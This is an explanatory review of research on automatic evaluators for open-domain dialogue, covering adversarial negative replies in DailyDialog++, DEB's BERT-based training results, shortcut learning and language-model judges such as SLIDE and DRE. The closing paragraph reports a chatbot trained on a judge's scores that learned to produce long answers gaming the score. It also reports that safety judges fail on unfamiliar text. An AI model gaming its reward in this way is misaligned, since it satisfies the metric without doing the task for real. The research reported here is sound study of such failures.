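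Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) used the much larger GPT-3 in *PNEG*. They gave it two examples from DailyDialog++ and asked for five irrelevant replies containing keywords from the conversation. When they asked for "negative" replies instead, GPT-3 wrote emotionally negative ones. The replies for each context cost about three cents, roughly a tenth of what human annotators cost.

Lee and colleagues trained BERT to pick the one good reply from a set that included five adversarial negatives. Its accuracy was 67.4% when trained with only random negatives, 93.7% with GPT-3's replies added and 95.4% with the human ones added. Accuracy was still about 94% when the examples shown to GPT-3 came from only nine contexts, so a small set of human examples may be enough.

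Lee and colleagues also had people judge how hard the replies were in 100 contexts. The judges rated 47.4% of DailyDialog++'s own adversarial negatives as no harder than random ones, 51.2% as hard, and 1.4% as acceptable replies. The researchers counted ties as "no harder than random", so 47.4% may be too high. It isn't surprising that people found so many of the negatives easy, since a person can tell at once that a remark about opening a window has nothing to do with a boast about fitness, while an evaluator that relies on shared words can't.

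GPT-3's replies were about as hard (52.2%), but 4.2% of them were acceptable, three times the rate for human-written replies. Training on those acceptable replies as if they were bad teaches the evaluator to reject good ones.

Zhao and colleagues later had GPT-4 write misleading replies for two other datasets, using nearly the same instructions the DailyDialog++ annotators had received. In one conversation, someone calls *Black Panther* one of the best movies of 2018 and asks for an opinion. GPT-4's misleading reply describes one of the best pizzas the speaker ate that year.

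### What a model might learn instead of relevance

Adversarial negatives can also be used as training data, but a model could then learn shortcuts from the way people wrote them. The annotators followed instructions to borrow words from the context, and their misleading replies are about a third longer than the good ones. A model could learn that long replies full of borrowed words are bad, and do well on the test without learning much about relevance.

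This affects any result from an evaluator trained on adversarial negatives, including DEB's, but it doesn't undermine the second experiment, because the evaluators there had never been trained on them and couldn't have learned the habit.

There is some evidence that a model trained on adversarial negatives learns a shortcut instead of relevance. When Sai and colleagues trained BERT+DNN only on adversarial negatives, its accuracy on random ones was 60.49%, compared with 74.67% after training on random ones. A model that had learned relevance should easily reject a sentence from an unrelated conversation. BERT+DNN more likely learned to reject replies that reuse words from the conversation, a cue that an unrelated sentence lacks.

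Lee and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect on PersonaChat, a dataset in which speakers play assigned characters. For this dataset, their adversarial test used a line copied from the conversation as the misleading reply. Training with negatives generated by GPT-3 raised the share of correct choices on this test from 31.6% to 68.4%, but lowered it from 81.5% to 77.4% on random negatives.

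Replies from real chatbots are a better test of the training, because they weren't written under instructions to borrow words from the context. Gupta and colleagues collected 1,500 human ratings of replies to DailyDialog contexts. Chatbots wrote or selected most of these replies. A classifier trained with random negatives had a Pearson correlation of 0.296 with the ratings. Adding the human-written adversarial negatives raised this to 0.348, and adding Key-sem's raised it to 0.382.

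So training on the human-written negatives helps, but the gain is much less impressive than the jump from 77.82% to 91.22% on the adversarial test. Gupta and colleagues attributed the strong test result partly to people having written the training and test replies in the same way. They also suggested that people find it hard to imitate chatbots' mistakes, such as answering as the wrong speaker. For example, a job applicant who is asked what salary they expect might offer to pay the interviewer for overtime.

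## DEB: what large-scale pretraining fixed and what it did not

Sai and colleagues built DEB (Dialog Evaluation using BERT) to test whether a model trained on hundreds of millions of conversations still needs special examples of misleading replies. It might not, because it would already have learned which replies tend to follow which remarks. They claimed no new architecture, but trained BERT further on 727 million Reddit exchanges and measured how much the extra scale helped.

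### How DEB scores a reply

DEB starts from BERT base, the smaller of the two versions Google first released, which has 110 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Google had trained it to fill in hidden words and to predict whether one passage follows another. DEB's task is much like the second. It predicts whether a reply fits a conversation, and it doesn't need a reference reply to do so.

DEB takes the context and the candidate reply as one sequence, with a marker at the start and another between the two parts. BERT gives each word or piece of a word a vector, then updates it in 12 layers using information from the other vectors. The vector for "push" in a reply can therefore depend on whether the context was about push-ups or windows. ADEM compressed the context and the reply into separate vectors before comparing them. DEB also has no equivalent of ADEM's linear formula, so it can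 give a low score to a reply whose vector lies between those of two good replies.

A final layer turns the vector at the start marker into p, the probability that the reply fits. The standard way to train such a model is to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log p for a good reply, or −log(1 − p) for a bad one

When the model assigns a p of 0.9 to a reply, the loss is about 0.1 if the reply is good and about 2.3 if it is bad, so confident mistakes lead to the largest corrections.

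In the Reddit stage, the positive reply is the one somebody posted, and the negative reply comes from another conversation. The model then makes a single pass through the DailyDialog++ training data, again with random negatives.

### More conversations, same weakness

These are the accuracies after each stage, on tests with equal numbers of good and bad replies:

| Training | Random negatives | Adversarial negatives |
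|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 72.65% | 58.10% |
| After Reddit | 84.16% | 59.82% |
| After DailyDialog++ as well | 88.29% | 66.75% |

Pretraining on Reddit raised DEB's score by 11.5 points on random negatives but only 1.7 points on adversarial ones. Although DailyDialog++ has fewer than 100,000 good replies, one pass of training on it added another 4.1 points on random negatives and 6.9 on adversarial ones.

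The model rejects a larger share of random negatives than of adversarial ones, and, as with the older evaluators, this gap is twice the difference between the two accuracies. It was 29 percentage points for plain BERT, 49 after training on Reddit and 43 after training on DailyDialog++. So the Reddit training made the model much better at rejecting random replies without a matching improvement on adversarial ones. This is probably because a model can reject most random replies by subject alone, so training on millions more of them does little to teach it subtler distinctions.

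The finished DEB beat RUBER-Large by about six points on random negatives, but on adversarial ones it was behind, with 66.75% against 68.94%.

Even the 66.75% figure overstates how well DEB spots misleading replies, because it averages DEB's results on good and misleading replies. DEB accepted 87.9% of the good replies but rejected only 45.6% of the misleading ones (the adversarial negatives). It therefore accepted 54.4% of the misleading replies, or about 3,100 of the 5,710 in the test set, whereas random guessing would have accepted about half.

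It's also unclear whether DEB needed Reddit pretraining to perform as well as it did. The BERT classifier that Gupta and colleagues trained with random negatives wasn't pretrained on Reddit, yet it beat DEB by 11 points on the adversarial test and did about as well on the random one. It did have some advantages over DEB, such as speaker information and up to three passes through the training data instead of one, but these take far less computation than training on 727 million conversations.

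### Training on misleading replies

Training on a small number of misleading replies, or adversarial negatives, helped DEB much more than pretraining on Reddit had. When Sai and colleagues added roughly 500 of them, from about 100 contexts, to the training data, DEB's rejection rate for adversarial negatives rose from 45.6% to 70.85%. Trained on the full set of random and adversarial negatives, DEB reached 92.65% accuracy on the adversarial test and 88.67% on the random one. It could therefore get better at rejecting misleading replies without getting worse at rejecting random ones.

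One explanation is that DEB could already represent the difference between a relevant reply and a misleading one, and needed only a few examples to start using it. Another is that DEB only learned to recognise the annotators' style, since people wrote the training and test negatives following the same instructions. The speed of the improvement doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a model can also learn a simple cue from 500 examples.

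The final accuracies somewhat support the second explanation. DEB did better on the adversarial test than on the random one because its rejection rate was about 8 percentage points higher for replies written to fool it than for replies taken from unrelated conversations. A model that had learned relevance should reject the random replies at least as often. Mislabelled replies account for a bit under half of the difference, since about 5% of the random negatives were relevant, while the judges in Lee and colleagues' study found only 1.4% of the adversarial ones acceptable.

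However, automatically generated negative replies also help. Gupta and colleagues trained a Poly-encoder, a model that ranks candidate replies, and had it pick the one good reply from a set that included five human-written adversarial negatives. It chose correctly 68.4% of the time when trained with random negatives, 75.8% with negatives from mask-and-fill, and 78.8% with those from Key-sem.

In their classification test, the program's replies produced roughly two thirds of the improvement that human-written ones did. So a good part of the benefit probably doesn't depend on the annotators' style. It could still depend on borrowed words, because Key-sem also takes its keywords from the context. A more convincing test would be to train DEB on the human-written negatives and test it on misleading replies that people wrote without being told to reuse words.

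### Scrambled words, other datasets and human ratings

Sai and colleagues also repeated one of their ADEM tests, in which they reversed the word order of good replies. DEB did better than ADEM, whose average score didn't change at all, but it still accepted 60.0% of the reversed replies, which are nonsense. As with ADEM, the likely reason is that the bad replies in training lacked scrambled text.

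DEB transferred fairly well to some other datasets. Its accuracy was 82.71% on Twitter conversations and 78.55% on PersonaChat, but only 62.74% on Holl-E, a set of conversations about films. Speakers in Holl-E draw on reviews and plot summaries that aren't included in DEB's input, which may explain part of the drop.

Researchers usually test an evaluator by checking whether it agrees with people about replies from real systems. Sai and colleagues collected human ratings of replies from five systems, and DEB's scores for individual replies had a Spearman correlation of 0.523 with them. When they averaged the scores for each system, the correlation was 0.70 with a p-value of 0.18, so chance alone would produce a correlation that strong nearly one time in five. With only five systems, this means DEB ranked one system two places too high or too low and two others one place out. Sai and colleagues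 called this result unreliable. They were more careful than the ADEM researchers were about their correlation of 0.954, which came from four data points.

DEB did less well in a later comparison by another team. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Emphasising Structured Information*, had people rate 400 DailyDialog++ replies that were good or random and another 400 that were good or adversarial. DEB's Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.29 on the first set and 0.34 on the second.

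Their raters scored naturalness, coherence, engagingness and grounding in the facts of the conversation. DEB wasn't quite built for this, because it learned only to predict whether a reply fits, and a well-written but irrelevant reply can deserve full marks for naturalness. The paper's p-values also can't be right. It gives 0.2355 for a correlation of 0.47, but with 400 replies the p-value for a correlation that large is far below 0.0001. This is a reason not to rely on small differences between the correlations, though it doesn't prove that they are wrong.

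### Language models on the same replies

Large language models are far better than DEB at rejecting misleading replies, at least when they are told what to look for. *SLIDE*, by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, reported most of the following accuracies in 2024, and the same team added Claude 3 to the comparison in the 2025 DRE paper. The GPT models date from November 2023 and Claude 3 Haiku from March 2024.

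| Evaluator | Good replies accepted | Adversarial negatives rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIDE's small trained model | 91.83% | 90.28% | 91.05% |
| GPT-4 | 80.43% | 97.40% | 88.91% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.77% | 96.05% | 88.41% |
| Gemini | 80.62% | 95.13% | 87.86% |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.36% | 91.01% | 75.18% |
| DEB, trained on random negatives | 87.9% | 45.6% | 66.75% |

The comparison is unfair to this version of DEB, which had never trained on an adversarial negative. The language models' prompt explained what one is, in nearly the same words as the annotators' instructions, and gave five labelled examples. The version of DEB trained on both kinds of negative scored 92.65%, higher than any of the language models. SLIDE's small model, based on DistilBERT (a cut-down BERT with 66 million parameters), also outscored them. But DEB and SLIDE's model had both trained on thousands of replies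 written to the same instructions as the test, so their lead may not carry over to other kinds of mistake.

The prompt may also explain why the language models rejected so many good replies. Its warning about irrelevant replies that reuse words from the conversation could make a model more likely to reject good replies that also reuse those words. Rerunning the test without the warning would show how much effect it has.

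Two of the prompt's five examples label a candidate reply "Positive" even though it repeats an earlier line of the conversation word for word. Sai and colleagues had already found that ADEM overrated repeated context, and Vasselli and colleagues later found the same fault in UniEval. These examples practically amount to an instruction to make the same mistake, and the accuracies in the table wouldn't reveal the problem unless the test included copied lines.

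In two of the paper's examples, a language model gave a good reply and a bad one the same score. In the first, a speaker explains when the Dragon Boat Festival takes place, and the reply is "I did not hear about that." People rated it 4.70 out of 5. In the second, someone asks who would look after a dog or a cat, and the misleading reply is "Will you look after me once I get old?" People rated it 2.00. G-Eval, which prompts a language model for scores, gave both replies 2.25 when it used GPT-4. The examples come from researchers promoting a rival method, so they may not be typical.

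SLIDE combines the two models' scores because the small model was better at recognising good replies and GPT-4 at rejecting bad ones. It keeps the small model's score whenever that model accepts a reply, uses GPT-4's score if both reject it, and averages the two if only the small model rejects it. On 600 DailyDialog++ replies, the Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.709 for GPT-4 alone, 0.728 for the small model alone and 0.773 for the combination.

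DRE links the two more closely. It puts the small model's results into the language model's prompt and then uses them again to adjust the score that comes back. With Claude 3 Haiku, this raised the correlation from 0.670 to 0.753. With newer open models, Zhao and colleagues got smaller gains:

| Language model | Alone | With DRE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.635 | 0.699 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.648 | 0.694 |
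| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 0.670 | 0.703 |

All three combinations still score below the 0.728 that the small model reached alone. Adding a language model about a thousand times larger made the evaluator slightly worse, which suggests that much of DRE's success comes from the small model's training on DailyDialog++.

Yang and colleagues tried a different approach, giving the language model a graph of each sentence's structure. The graphs use Abstract Meaning Representation, which represents a sentence as concepts and the relations between them. In one of their examples, somebody asks whether a canyon is worth seeing, and the misleading reply calls a film worth watching. Both sentences contain "worth", but the graphs connect it to different things.

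On the adversarial set, two existing methods that use GPT-4 had Pearson correlations of 0.43 and 0.47 with human ratings. GPT-4 reached 0.55 with the graphs, and 0.56 with the graphs and a small trained model's score. The graphs seem to help, although part of the gain could come from the new method's own prompts.

Another of their examples shows a limit of the test. A speaker asks, "Do you have a girlfriend at school?" and the reply is "Are you still in touch with any of your old school friends?" They classify this as a misleading reply, but a person who wanted to avoid the question might well say it, so an evaluator that accepts it isn't clearly wrong.

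There don't appear to be any published DailyDialog++ accuracies for models released in 2026. Current models are much stronger than the ones in these studies and would probably reject nearly all of the misleading replies. It is harder to guess whether they would also accept more of the good replies, because that depends partly on the prompt and how strict a standard it sets.

Work on other tasks suggests that language-model judges can still fail when the material changes. *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (2026) used GPT-4 to judge a chatbot that plays a client for trainee counsellors. GPT-4 and human raters largely agreed that over 89% of the chatbot's replies were coherent and in character. When the researchers added out-of-context questions and unethical remarks from the counsellor, people still approved of about 85% of the replies, but GPT-4's ratings diverged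 from theirs because they reflected the counsellor's behaviour instead of the chatbot's replies. BLEU has almost the opposite problem, because it ignores the context completely.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that language-model judges of harmful output often fell to near-chance performance when the text differed from what developers had validated them on. The researchers tested specialised judges on replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the result applies to hard cases, not to every use of a language model as a judge.

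Using a judge's scores to train a chatbot is riskier still. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) did this with DailyDialog, the source of the conversations in DailyDialog++. A language-model judge scored replies on whether they matched the meaning of the real reply and were complete. The trained model learned to write long, explicitly reasoned answers that scored well but were very unlike the short replies people had given. Letting the model reason before it answered made this worse, because it became better at getting high scores.
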